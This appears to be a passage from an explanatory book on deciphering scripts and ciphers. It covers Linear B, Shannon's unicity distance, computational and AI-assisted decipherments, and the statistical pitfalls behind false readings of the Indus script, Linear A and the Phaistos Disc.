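A decipherer forcing Greek onto the tablets with an ordinary dictionary would have tended to find the classical forms, but the spellings *ko-wo* and *me-zo-e* rule those out. The *w* in the first and the final *e* in the second are written on the clay, so they do not depend on which unwritten sounds a reader supplies. Ventris is also unlikely to have planned the result, since he lacked the training in the history of Greek that Chadwick later brought to the work. The unfamiliar forms worried archaeologists and others who knew only classical Greek, but reassured specialists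 in the history of the language.

Palmer added an argument from two words that Ventris had identified in different ways. The sign *qe*, attached to the end of a word, means "and", and *qe-to-ro-* on the tripod tablet describes a vessel with four handles. The words for "and" and "four" also begin alike in Latin (*-que* and *quattuor*) and Sanskrit (*ca* and *catur*). The shared *qe* fits Greek, in which both words once began with *kw*. It does not rule out other languages of the same family, so by itself it would be weak evidence that the tablets were in Greek.

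### What remained uncertain

The tests supported most of the sign values and the identification of the language, but they left some values wrong or unidentified. Ventris and Chadwick had transcribed one sign as a second kind of *pa*, which turned out to be *qa*, and scholars later identified signs for *dwe* and *dwo*. A tablet from Pylos confirmed *dwo*, because the scribe used it to write the word "two" and put the figure 2 after it. S. Levin, a much stricter critic, tested the values again in 1964. About half the signs passed, and according to Chadwick the others failed only because the texts lacked the kind of evidence Levin required.

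Beattie observed that three of the nine words in a list of spices did not have the spellings expected for Greek. One was *ka-da-mi-ta*, where he expected *ka-ra-mi-ta*, "calamint". He thought these three were enough to discredit the other six. That goes too far, because wrong sound values would be unlikely to produce six good matches and three near misses. But the misses count somewhat against the decipherment, and an advocate who explains each one by an unknown feature of the dialect is making choices that the evidence does not constrain.

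Scholars revised the meanings they proposed for words more often than the sounds they assigned to signs. In 1953 Ventris and Chadwick translated part of a description of a chariot as a rail of fig-wood. Five years later Chadwick thought the same phrase described part of a bridle or headstall, made of leather. Nobody had found a certain meaning for *qe-to* on the tripod tablet, although Bennett suggested an early form of *pithos*, "storage jar". Scholars had proposed several translations for the descriptions of the tripods and had no way to choose between them.

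Personal names were the least secure readings. Context can show that a word is a man's name, but it seldom shows which name, and a picture of a man doesn't help. *E-ko-to* is probably Hektor. Chadwick was at first equally confident that *E-ke-ra₂-wo*, a man of the highest rank at Pylos, was the Greek name Ekhelawon, and used him as evidence that the rulers there were Greek. He withdrew the example after a new tablet was found with what seemed to be a different spelling of the name.

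## How much text is enough?

Chadwick could test Ventris's sign values on hundreds of different words. A decipherer with only three signs to explain could make them spell almost anything, and there would be no further text to reveal the mistake. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text is needed to rule out such false readings. He was writing about ciphers, which people design to hide messages, but his reasoning also applies to unread scripts, because in both cases the reader has to pick one key from an enormous number with little evidence besides the text.

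### Shannon's formula

A key is whatever a reader needs in order to turn the signs into language, such as a table that pairs each cipher letter with a real one. The unicity distance, U, is the length of text beyond which a reader can expect only one key to give a sensible message:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, measured in bits. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, the maximum information a letter could carry minus the information it carries in real text. For a 26-letter alphabet, the maximum is log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per letter. In real English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because spelling, grammar and sense make it partly predictable, so the redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter.

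A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message. For English the calculation runs as follows:

1. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so H(K) is 88.4 bits.
2. A random string of *n* letters is sensible English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2*n*).
3. About 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*) wrong keys will therefore give sensible English by accident.
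4. This number falls to 1 when *n* is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys would pass, although many produce the same text because they differ only in letters the message doesn't contain. With 40 letters, the chance that even one would pass is about 1 in 800 billion.

The figure of 28 letters depends on the estimate of redundancy, so it is not an exact boundary. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro uses a redundancy of 3.53 bits per letter, which gives 25 letters, then adds a safety margin that James Reeds derived in 1977 to reach 31. He also suggests that cryptologists might want a wider margin, perhaps 50% above the unicity distance, before calling a solution authenticated.

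A smaller key needs much less text. In about 1597 someone wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Moving each letter 12 places in the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, presumably Lord Leicester, a favourite of Elizabeth I. Shapiro allows for 24 possible shifts and 10,000 acceptable readings, and puts the chance of getting such a reading by accident at 1 in 458,000. But this counts only shifts, and a solver who also accepted any substitution table could turn those eight letters into many other phrases.

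### From ciphers to scripts

For a syllabary of 87 signs, about the size of Linear B, there are 87! ways to match signs to syllables, so the key entropy H(K) is about 440 bits. Each sign could carry at most log₂ 87, or 6.4 bits. Suppose half of this is redundant, a smaller share than in English because lists of names and goods are harder to predict than prose. The redundancy D is then 3.2 bits per sign, and the length of text needed, U, is 440 / 3.2, or about 138 signs, which is only about 45 words.

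This figure assumes that the decipherer knows the language, is looking for the right kind of key, and has a text without copying errors. The table shows what happens if the decipherer has more freedom.

| What the decipherer may do | Effect on the formula | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use one known language, with one spelling for each word | None | 138 |
| Choose among 100 known languages | 6.6 bits more key | 140 |
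| Choose between two spellings at every sign | 1 bit less redundancy | 200 |
| Treat one sign in ten as an error and replace it | 1.1 bits less redundancy | 210 |
| Change the vowel of any sign, with five to choose from | 2.3 bits less redundancy | 490 |
| Choose among ten spellings at every sign | 3.3 bits less redundancy | No length is enough |

The decipherer chooses the language only once, which adds a little to the key and raises the amount of text needed by about two signs. A choice that comes up again at every sign requires far more text, because a longer text also adds more choices. Shapiro gives a similar contrast for messages hidden in a fourteen-line poem. If the hidden letter is at the same position in every line, within the first ten letters, there are ten possibilities to check, but if the position can differ from line to line, there are 10¹⁴.

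The table also helps answer Beattie's complaint that a Linear B sign could stand for seventy syllables. For this purpose, how many Greek words one spelling could represent matters less than how many spellings the rules allow for one Greek word, and Ventris and Chadwick's rules mostly allow only one. Leaving out consonants still matters, because each sign then covers more of the Greek and is harder to predict, but it matters much less than Beattie's figure suggests.

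Having to choose between possible languages adds little to the amount of text needed, but only if scholars can read all the candidates. If the language is lost and has no known relatives, no one can recognise a sensible sentence in it, so the decipherer gets no benefit from its redundancy. The Phaistos Disc, whose language is unknown, has about 240 signs. That would be more than enough for a known language with strict spelling, but too few if the decipherer may change the vowels at will. Combining many texts in one script helps because the same key applies to all of them. But very short texts, like the Indus inscriptions, which average about five signs, leave little room for grammar and so are less redundant.

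### Unique but hard to find

Linear B remained unread for half a century although the tablets contained far more than 138 signs. A decipherer can use the formula to judge whether the right key would stand out, but not to find it. Even for simple substitution, a computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try them all.

Codebreakers look for keys that are partly right and improve them. HowStuffWorks' *Why Historical Cryptologists Need to Be 'Part Mozart, Part Accountant'* describes hill climbing, the method a team used to read letters by Mary, Queen of Scots. The computer assigns letters to the symbols at random, decrypts the message and scores how readable it is. It then changes the assignment slightly, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. The score usually depends on short groups of letters, which contain only part of the redundancy of English.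 Shapiro calculates that a solver who relies on groups of three letters can use only 1.41 bits of redundancy per letter, and so needs about 63 letters instead of 25.

### Programs that read Ugaritic and Linear B

Researchers have tested decipherment programs on already deciphered scripts so that they could score the results. In *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010) illustrate their approach with English words written with digits for letters: 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two words share the stem *152-*, followed by the endings *-34* and *-5*. If the language is close to English, these endings could be *-ed* and *-s*, which makes 3 *e*, 4 *d* and 5 *s*. The third word then reads *des?*, presumably *desk*, so 2 is *k*. The stem *152-* is therefore *?sk*, which must be *ask*.

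Their program looked for such patterns statistically in 7,386 different Ugaritic words, using the Hebrew Bible as its source for the related language. It matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the right Hebrew ones. It also found the correct Hebrew word for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that have Hebrew cognates, compared with 29% for an older method that treated Ugaritic as a substitution cipher. But only 2,155 of the words had identified cognates, so even with nearly every letter matched, the program correctly translated only about 1,300 words, or 18% of the vocabulary.

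The researchers also gave the program a great deal of help. They chose Hebrew as the comparison language, provided texts with the words already separated, and supplied a list of Hebrew prefixes and suffixes with their frequencies. They also built in the fact that Ugaritic has eight more letters than Hebrew.

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, did not use the list of prefixes and suffixes. In each round, a neural network learned to convert the spelling of a word in the lost language into that of its relative in the known one. A second algorithm then used the network's output to find the best overall pairing of the two vocabularies, and the network trained on that pairing in the next round.

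| Test | Words in lost and known language | Cognates correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, including words with no partner | 7,353 and 41,263 | 65.9% |
| Linear B and Greek, every word with a partner | 919 and 919 | 84.7% |
| Linear B and Greek names only | 919 and 455 | 67.3% |

The test with names imitates the way Ventris used Amnisos and Knossos. About half of the Linear B words in it had no counterpart in the Greek list, but the test was still much easier than his task. The researchers took the Linear B words from a published lexicon and removed those with uncertain translations, leaving only words that scholars had already matched with Greek. They also gave the system Greek as the related language, whereas Ventris had favoured Etruscan for twelve years.

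Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On Ugaritic, the score fell to zero when they removed either the rule that related words keep their sounds in the same order or the direct link between each character and its counterpart. It fell to 8.6% without the repeated pairing of vocabularies. Much of the system's accuracy came from its built-in knowledge of how languages change, because without that guidance the neural network had too many possible keys to choose from.

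The tests of these older programs would be hard to repeat with the general AI models of 2026. Those models were almost certainly trained on accounts of both decipherments, so a correct reading of Linear B might be reproduced from the training data. Unsolved ciphers are a better test because they have no published answer.

### Ciphers that confirm their own solutions

The Copiale cipher shows how much a known language helps. NDTV's *Codebreakers Hope To Use AI to Unearth History's Well-Kept Secrets* describes it as a 105-page manuscript by German occultists of the 1700s. Kevin Knight, who also co-wrote the Ugaritic study, solved it in 2011 with Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer of Uppsala University. The manuscript's strange symbols carried the message, and most of its ordinary Roman letters only marked spaces between words. The team had first assumed that the Roman letters carried the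 message and the symbols were padding. Once they had the right kind of key, they could read page after page of German, including a secret society's initiation ritual that involved plucking a hair from the candidate's eyebrow.

The Copiale manuscript has since become a standard test. In the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026), Oliveros-Blanco, Fornés and colleagues use it to try out a program that produces the hidden text directly from images of the pages. The usual approach is to transcribe the symbols first, so any transcription mistake carries over into the decryption.

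By that autumn, people with little training in codebreaking were solving old ciphers with general AI models. Carter Church, an engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scan of an 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's commanders. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, the model identified about 1,300 marks of 155 different kinds and found a partial key of 33 values that a historian had already catalogued. It then wrote a program to work out the rest. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that the model ran for about six hours, while Church spent a few evenings on it.

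Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. Shannon's formula supports this. Some of the signs stand for whole words, and if each of the 155 signs could represent any of 1,000 letters and words, the key would have about 1,545 bits. If French is about as redundant as English, about 480 signs would be enough, and the letter has 1,300. The content also fits outside evidence, because Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène to send Marmont a briefing in cipher, and the text gives the positions of French and allied troops. Five signs remain ambiguous because each occurs only once, so a long message can leave parts of the key unsettled even when its general sense is not in doubt.

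The solution to a cipher in a known language can largely be verified from the deciphered message. Once the key is fixed, the solver has nothing left to adjust, and anyone who knows the language can see whether the whole message makes sense. This check is not enough for an undeciphered script whose language is also disputed, because a critic can reject the proposed language along with the reading.

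The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports dozens of new solutions. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's work, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expected some of the others to remain unsolved for years because there was less data relevant to solving them.

### Urquhart's numbers

In a few cases, the difficulty was working out what kind of key the cipher used. A 1653 book by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ends with two lines of 32 numbers each. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model solved them in 44 minutes. The lines follow 32 short paragraphs, one for each number in a line. The first number gives the position of a word in the first paragraph, the second number gives the position of a word in the second, and so on. The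 initials of these words spell out a couplet, rhyming *and* with *land*, that asks God to support Charles II and make him "the supreme ruler of this land".

Earlier solvers had tried to give each number a fixed letter, which could never have worked because the number 20 occurs five times in the second line and stands for I, U, P, E and M. The new rule leaves almost nothing to adjust, apart from counting one two-word Latin phrase as a single word. Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy, and trying a million rules would add only 20 bits to the key. Even if the model had tried that many, it would have had no realistic chance of finding a couplet by accident.

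The model applied a similar rule to a longer cipher of Urquhart's, with 285 numbers, by counting words on successive pages of a book from 1652. This solution needed more adjustments: of the 275 positions the model could read, 44 were one to three words off, and it had to shift the page count by one from the 159th number onwards. The shift is a single choice, so it takes few bits to specify. Specifying which 44 positions to correct, and by how much, takes about 1 bit per letter, which leaves about 2 bits of redundancy for each of the 275 letters. Nine letters in the fifth line make no sense.

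Other evidence does not depend on the message. In the other 231 positions, the number leads to the first word on the page that begins with the required letter, as expected if a man was looking for words by hand. Klaus Schmeh pointed out on ScienceBlogs (2019) that small numbers were the most common in the longer cipher, and guessed that they stood for letters and the larger ones for words. Searching by hand explains the pattern, because Urquhart usually found a suitable word near the top of the page.

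Some readers questioned the source of the shorter cipher, which Jaff had taken from an 1834 edition. Comments under Schneier (2026), *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, pass on a claim that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks it. Another commenter, kjfriedo (2026), replied that a copy in the National Library of Scotland contains it. Blog comments are weak evidence either way, and someone would have to inspect the copies to settle the matter. But the dispute is about who wrote the numbers and when, and the couplet would still be the right reading if a later printer had added them.

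## Why do false decipherments look convincing?

Urquhart's couplet persuades readers because it makes sense, but most false decipherments also make sense, and the people who propose them are usually sincere. A false reading becomes likely when the texts are short, the rules leave many free choices, the dictionary is large, and the interpreter keeps adjusting the key until the text makes sense.

### Goats in English, fish in Finnish

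Suppose excavators find four short texts written with three signs: a circle, a triangle and a square. One scholar thinks the language is English, and another thinks it is Finnish, which has no known relationship to English. Both assume that each sign stands for a consonant, and that a reader may add any vowels and double any consonant. The first scholar reads the circle as *g*, the triangle as *t* and the square as *s*. The second reads them as *k*, *l* and *t*.

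| Text | English reading | Finnish reading |
|---|---|---|
| ○△ | *goat* | *kala*, "fish" |
| △○ | *tag* | *luku*, "number" |
| ○△□ | *goats* | *kalat*, "fish" (plural) |
| □△ | *site* | *tili*, "account" |

The English reader has found a herder's records, and the Finnish reader has found a fish merchant's. Both can even cite grammar as evidence, because each reads the square at the end of the third text as a plural marker.

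Neither scholar needed much luck to find a key that worked. If each of the three signs stands for a different one of 20 consonants, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible keys. Suppose that half of all pairs of consonants, and a fifth of all groups of three, make an English word if the reader can add any vowels. Then about 6,840 × (1/2)³ × 1/5, or 171, of these keys will turn all four texts into English words. A scholar who tries one key after another will soon find one of them, and the published article will probably not list the keys that failed.

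A new text would normally expose the mistake, but it can fail to do so when scholars can still choose the vowels and word divisions. Suppose the next find reads ○□△○△□. The English scholar divides it into *guest goats*, and the Finnish scholar into *kattila*, "kettle", and *kalat*. Both decipherments appear to have passed a test on new evidence. If each sign had to keep one vowel, the Finnish decipherment would have failed at the second text. The word *kala* would make the circle *ka* and the triangle *la*, so the second text would read *laka* instead of *luku*.

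### A hundred readings of the Indus script

The Indus civilisation flourished in what is now Pakistan and north-western India between about 2600 and 1900 BC. It left roughly 4,000 inscribed objects, mostly seals, tablets and pottery. The texts average fewer than five signs. Nobody knows what language the people spoke, and no one has found a bilingual inscription.

Robinson (2015), in *Cracking the Indus Script*, counted more than 100 claimed decipherments of the script since the 1920s. If at most one in a hundred is right, a new claim that relies on the same methods starts with about a 1 in 100 chance at best. The number of claims has grown quickly since January 2025, when the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a decipherment. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies the script, told The Indian Express' *The Indus Code* that he received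 some 200 claims by email in the first two months. With so many people trying, some will find impressive coincidences, and they are the ones most likely to announce a result.

Decipherers can even choose which signs to count as distinct. One standard list has 417 signs and another has more than 700, because scholars disagree about which small differences matter. A decipherer can therefore treat two similar signs as different to give them different sounds, or treat them as the same to ignore an awkward detail.

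### Tamil, and then Japanese

On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) reports that Claude first said the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj then asked how anyone had deciphered Linear B without one, and tried to imitate that method.

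The study assumes that most Indus signs stand for whole words, that many seals carry names and titles, and that each seal has an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and found the matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a family of languages in central and eastern India. It then assessed which language's proper names best fitted the seals. Raj's answer was Tamil. The study claims to have deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86% of the legible signs on the seals.

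As a control, the team scrambled the signs on the seals and tried each language again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals gave no readings, the pattern in the real ones was probably genuine.

A successful result would show that the method reads real seals more easily than jumbled signs. But the order of signs on the seals is not random. Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, shuffled the signs within 1,916 inscriptions a thousand times, and every shuffled version was less orderly than the original. A method that looks for an opener, a middle, a count and a closer should therefore do better on real seals than on scrambled ones, whatever the signs mean. Scrambling cannot show that the language is Tamil, that the sign values are right, or that the signs record a language at all.

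The comparison with Sanskrit and Munda addresses the choice of language, but a script full of pictures will better fit any language with many names made of words for things that are easy to draw. Puns give decipherers even more freedom to find a match. The Tamil word *min*, for example, means both "fish" and "star", and the Finnish scholar Asko Parpola has long used this pun to argue for a language from the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil.

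Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that anyone could manipulate the system by picking "picture-friendly" names. He tried Raj's code with Japanese and found that it could produce a reading of the same seal. Nobody supposes that Indus seal-carvers wrote Japanese, so this is a better control than scrambling the signs. It keeps their real order and changes the language, which is the disputed part of the claim.

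Garlapati concluded that the script remains undeciphered. His test shows that a plausible Tamil reading of a seal is very weak evidence for Tamil. Whether Tamil fits the whole corpus better than Japanese does is still open and depends on the total scores. A fair comparison would test Tamil against several languages the script could not have recorded, using name lists of the same size and equally generous rules for interpreting the pictures.

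### Sanskrit words from signs without sounds

An earlier paper, *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* by the pseudonymous yajnadevam (2024), uses Shannon's work on ciphers to argue that the inscriptions are in Sanskrit. It treats the script as a cipher in which several signs can share one sound. The paper claims to read every inscription and translates more than 500 of them.

If N signs can each take any of *p* sounds, there are *pᴺ* keys, and the key entropy is N log₂ *p*. With redundancy as a fraction, ρ, of the maximum, the length of text needed is:

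(N log₂ *p*) / (ρ log₂ *p*) = N / ρ

For 439 distinct signs and a redundancy of 0.7, this comes to about 627 signs of text. The surviving inscriptions contain many more, so yajnadevam concludes that the solution must be unique.

The formula is valid only if the texts really are in the proposed language and the decipherer follows the rules the calculation assumes. One of yajnadevam's own examples shows how easily the calculation can go wrong. A three-letter word whose first two letters are the same is supposed to have only one English solution, *eel*, but a dictionary that includes *ooh* and *aah* has at least three. Sanskrit has very large dictionaries, and its words change their endings and merge with their neighbours, so a string of sounds can count as correct in many more ways.

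Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tested this kind of argument on material with no language in it. A computer program generated 3,000 inscriptions for an imaginary civilisation, using 419 different signs and averaging 4.6 signs per inscription. Every sign has a meaning, but none represents a sound. One inscription shows the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild, grain, a single tally mark and a closing sign, and records a potter's right to one measure of grain.

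A second program then looked for keys that would turn the signs into letters and the inscriptions into strings of dictionary words. It succeeded in three languages:

| Language and rules | Texts read, using the whole corpus to find the key | Texts read, when kept back from the search | Texts read with random keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, strict | 83% | 74% | 7% |
| Sanskrit, strict | 88% | 61% | 6% |
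| Tamil, strict | 68% | 44% | 9% |
| Sanskrit, loose | 97% | 93% | 28% |

The strict rules let the program assign several signs to the same letter, but allowed no other flexibility. The loose rules also let it insert an *a* after a consonant, swap similar sounds, and apply Sanskrit rules for endings and for joining words.

The result for held-out texts is the most troubling, because a key that reads 93% of new texts would normally look like a success. As with *guest goats*, the key keeps producing Sanskrit words because new inscriptions use the same common signs in the same positions, and the key turns those signs into frequent Sanskrit sounds. But when Raghavendra repeated the search on six different samples of the inscriptions, the six keys agreed on the values of only 9% of the signs, even though each read more than 93% of the corpus.

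The experiment shows that reading nearly every text as dictionary words does not establish a decipherment. The invented corpus was also almost 22 times the supposed minimum length. The experiment did not exactly repeat yajnadevam's work, whose published code includes handwritten rules for only 32 signs and no complete procedure for the rest.

Scholars usually date the oldest Sanskrit hymns to about 1500 BC or later, several centuries after the Indus cities declined, so it would also be very surprising to find an even later form of Sanskrit on the seals. Martin Schwartz, a specialist in Iranian languages, commented on Language Log's *Decipherment of the Indus script* that he had watched presentations by yajnadevam and by Steve Bonta, who reads the signs as names from the Vedas, and found neither convincing.

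### Do the signs record speech at all?

Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in 2004 that the Indus signs were not writing. They pointed out that the inscriptions are extremely short, that long sequences of signs rarely recur, and that many signs occur only once. They thought the signs were used more like heraldic emblems. The archaeologist Massimo Vidale and others disputed this.

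In 2009 Rao and his colleagues answered with a measure called conditional entropy, which expresses how uncertain the next sign is to someone who knows the present one:

H = −Σ p(a, b) log₂ p(b | a)

Here p(a, b) is the proportion of neighbouring pairs that consist of sign *a* followed by sign *b*, and p(b | a) is the probability that *b* comes next after *a*. H is 0 bits if only one sign can follow each sign, and 3 bits if eight signs are always equally likely to come next. Nair's figure for the Indus texts is 3.2 bits, equivalent to about 9 equally likely signs, compared with 4.6 bits, or about 24 signs, after shuffling. Rao's group found that the Indus script resembled languages such as Sanskrit and Tamil more than DNA or Western classical music, and took this as evidence that the script encodes language.

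Sproat and the linguist Mark Liberman objected that many other things fall in the same range. If someone draws signs at random from a list in which a few are common and most are rare, the sequence has no grammar or order, but its conditional entropy is still intermediate. Rao's group replied that they had offered entropy as one piece of evidence that made language more probable, not as proof.

That is a reasonable way to argue, but its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often writing produces these values than emblems, ritual symbols and accounting marks do. Nobody has worked this out for a representative range of such systems. Raghavendra's invented emblems scored 5.2 bits, between English letters at 3.5 and English words at 5.7. These figures can't be compared with Nair's, which were estimated by a different method. In 2010, Rob Lee and colleagues used a related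 test to argue that the carvings on Pictish stones in Scotland were writing, but that test also classifies the invented emblems, and even a series of dice rolls, as syllabic writing.

In 2014 Sproat compared writing with several systems that he took to be non-linguistic, including totem poles, the stars painted on American barns, and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones. He proposed measuring how often repeated signs in a text are next to each other. In writing they are usually apart, like the two *a*'s in *kala*, while repeated emblems often stand side by side. He classified a system as linguistic if fewer than 10% of the repeats were adjacent. In the Indus texts he used, 23 of the 40 repeats were adjacent, or 58%.

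This test classifies Raghavendra's emblems correctly, at 65%. But 40 repeats is a small sample, and genuine writing also contains adjacent repeats when writers repeat a sign to show a number. Rao and his colleagues disputed the measure in 2015, and Sproat replied the same year.

Nair approached the original objections differently, by generating two kinds of artificial non-language and comparing them with the Indus texts on several measures at once:

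| Measure | Indus texts | Invented heraldry | Invented administrative codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of three or more signs found in different texts | 565 | 310 | 339 |
| Sequences of six or more signs found in different texts | 11 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of signs that occur only once | 33% | 10% | 44% |
| How strongly common signs keep to one position (0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Long sequences do recur, though not often, which weakens one of the 2004 arguments. Neither model matches the Indus texts on every measure. This is weak evidence for language because the Indus values for the last two measures lie between those of the two models, and a mixture of emblems and administrative codes might also fall there. Nair's generators also failed to reproduce some statistics of the real emblem systems they were based on.

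The signs do follow an order, but so far the statistics cannot show whether it comes from grammar. A single inscription a few hundred signs long would be stronger evidence against Farmer and his colleagues than any of these measures.

Some progress may be possible without settling the dispute. Bahata Ansumali Mukhopadhyay, a computer scientist in Bengaluru, argues that the signs convey meaning without spelling the words of any language. Rao told Live Science (*Will the Indus Valley script ever be deciphered?*) that the chances of a full decipherment from the existing texts "are not very high", but that scholars may be able to reconstruct the number system. Some inscriptions have tally marks next to signs that probably represent objects, and excavators have found standard weights in the ratios 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Reconstructing the number system would rest on arithmetic, as the reading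 of the Linear A word for "total" does, so scholars would not need to know the language.

### One sign in a Minoan prayer

Tom Di Mino's Semitic reading of Linear A depends on the first word of the dedication formula, a word that takes different forms at five sanctuaries. At Mount Iouktas it is *a-ta-i-\*301-wa-ja*. All of its signs except \*301 have sound values from Linear B. AI Clambake reports that on 22 May 2026 Di Mino read \*301 as *na*. With that value, the last three signs contain the consonants *n-w-y*, a Semitic root meaning "dwell".

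Di Mino took the values of *wa* and *ja* from Linear B and could not adjust them, which counts in his favour. But he was free to choose the first consonant. Hebrew also has the roots *q-w-y*, "hope", *ṣ-w-y*, "command", *ʾ-w-y*, "desire", and *l-w-y*, "join" (dictionaries usually list them with a final *h*). Several of these would suit a prayer as well as "dwell" does, so he could have given \*301 another value and still found an appropriate verb.

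The same inscription contains the usual sign for *na* four times. If \*301 were also *na*, as Di Mino proposes, the scribe would have had two signs for one syllable. Egyptian did have two signs for *t*, but Champollion could show that scribes used them interchangeably. Showing that scribes also interchanged \*301 and the usual *na* sign would be much better evidence than a suitable Hebrew root.

Di Mino used Claude Code, a programming tool, to write scripts that search the digitised Linear A texts. He proposes values for 40 signs, including 13 previously unread ones, and a list of 408 translated words. He also proposes values for five unread signs in Linear B. These may be the fairest test of his work, because Linear B is known to record Greek. If his values turned unexplained words into recognisable Greek, it would be hard to attribute the result to his choice of a Semitic dictionary.

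The linguists reviewing the work had given no verdict when the announcement appeared. Specialists had never widely accepted Cyrus Gordon's earlier Semitic readings, published in *Antiquity* in 1957. Anyone proposing a new version needs to explain why it succeeds where his did not, and cannot do that just by translating more words.

### The many translations of the Phaistos Disc

The Phaistos Disc is even easier to misread, because no other text is known for certain to use the same script. Interpreters have read it as a Greek call to arms, a prayer to a goddess, an astronomical record, and a letter about land written in Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia. Jan Best, who had read the tablet HT 31 as Semitic, co-wrote the Luwian version. These readings contradict each other, so at most one is right, although each made sense to whoever proposed it.

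Brent Davis compared trial sound values for the disc with Linear A but did not attempt a translation. For one sign he considered *qi* and *wa*. Naked Science reports that *qi-tu* occurs twice in Linear A and *wa-tu* once, and that such matches helped him judge which value fitted better. A difference of one occurrence is very weak evidence. For nine signs that were still ambiguous, he also considered how common certain combinations were.

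One possible test is to choose the values from one side of the disc alone and then count how many new pairs on the other side occur in Linear A. The share would probably be lower than the one Davis reported, but more informative.

### Checks that can expose a false reading

A decipherer can remove much of the danger of a false match by publishing the list of signs, the language, the dictionary and the spelling rules before trying them on new texts. Ventris circulated working papers that had part of this effect, since they fixed his proposals before Blegen tried them on the tripod tablet. In most disputed cases, outsiders cannot tell how many alternatives the author tried and rejected.

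Researchers should then test the same method with several controls. Scrambled texts show whether it depends on the real order of the signs, impossible languages show whether it can distinguish one language from another, and invented emblems like Raghavendra's show whether it can detect that there is no language to find. A method that produces readings for all three is useless as evidence, however good its translations are.

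Sign values should also be stable when people repeat the decipherment on different parts of the corpus. Most of the Kushan consonant values stayed the same despite the dispute over the language, while the six keys for the invented emblems had almost nothing in common.

Finally, the reading has to predict something that its author could not adjust. Readings of Linear B matched the pictures on the tripod tablet, and readings of Egyptian matched the Greek text of the Canopus Decree. The Indus corpus offers few such tests, because the animals on the seals do not obviously illustrate the signs above them. New seals with short inscriptions would mostly test whether a key keeps producing sense, which false keys can also do. Excavators have barely touched many of the known Indus sites, and Rao hopes they will find longer texts or a bilingual one.

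## How are the words and sounds of dead languages recovered?

Linguists use the comparative method to work out the sounds and words of an unrecorded language from those of its descendants. They can sometimes test a published reconstruction against texts or dialects discovered later, as they did with *korwos*, "boy", using Linear B.

### From resemblance to rule

The Polynesian languages show how the method works. In the table, ʻ stands for a catch in the throat, like the one in the middle of *uh-oh*, and an asterisk marks a reconstructed form.

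| Meaning | Tongan | Samoan | Māori | Hawaiian | Ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | *tolu* | *tolu* | *toru* | *kolu* | \**tolu* |
| taboo | *tapu* | *tapu* | *tapu* | *kapu* | \**tapu* |
| man | *tangata* | *tangata* | *tangata* | *kanaka* | \**tangata* |
| octopus | *feke* | *feʻe* | *wheke* | *heʻe* | \**feke* |
| canoe | *vaka* | *vaʻa* | *waka* | *waʻa* | \**waka* |

1. The linguist collects words with similar meanings, preferring basic ones such as numbers and parts of the body, because people borrow these less often.
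2. The next task is to find sounds that correspond repeatedly. Where the other three languages have *t*, Hawaiian has *k*, including both times in the word for "man". Where Tongan and Māori have *k*, Samoan and Hawaiian have ʻ.
3. The linguist then proposes an original sound for each correspondence. "Taboo" and "canoe" need different ones, because Tongan has *t* in one and *k* in the other. The simplest choice is *t* for "taboo", since only Hawaiian then needs a change.
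4. The changes may need an order. In Hawaiian, *k* must have become ʻ before *t* became *k*. Otherwise the new *k* would have changed too, and "taboo" would now be *ʻapu*.
5. The rules should also work for words that played no part in finding them. Māori *ika*, "fish", and *mata*, "eye", ought to correspond to *iʻa* and *maka* in Hawaiian, and they do.

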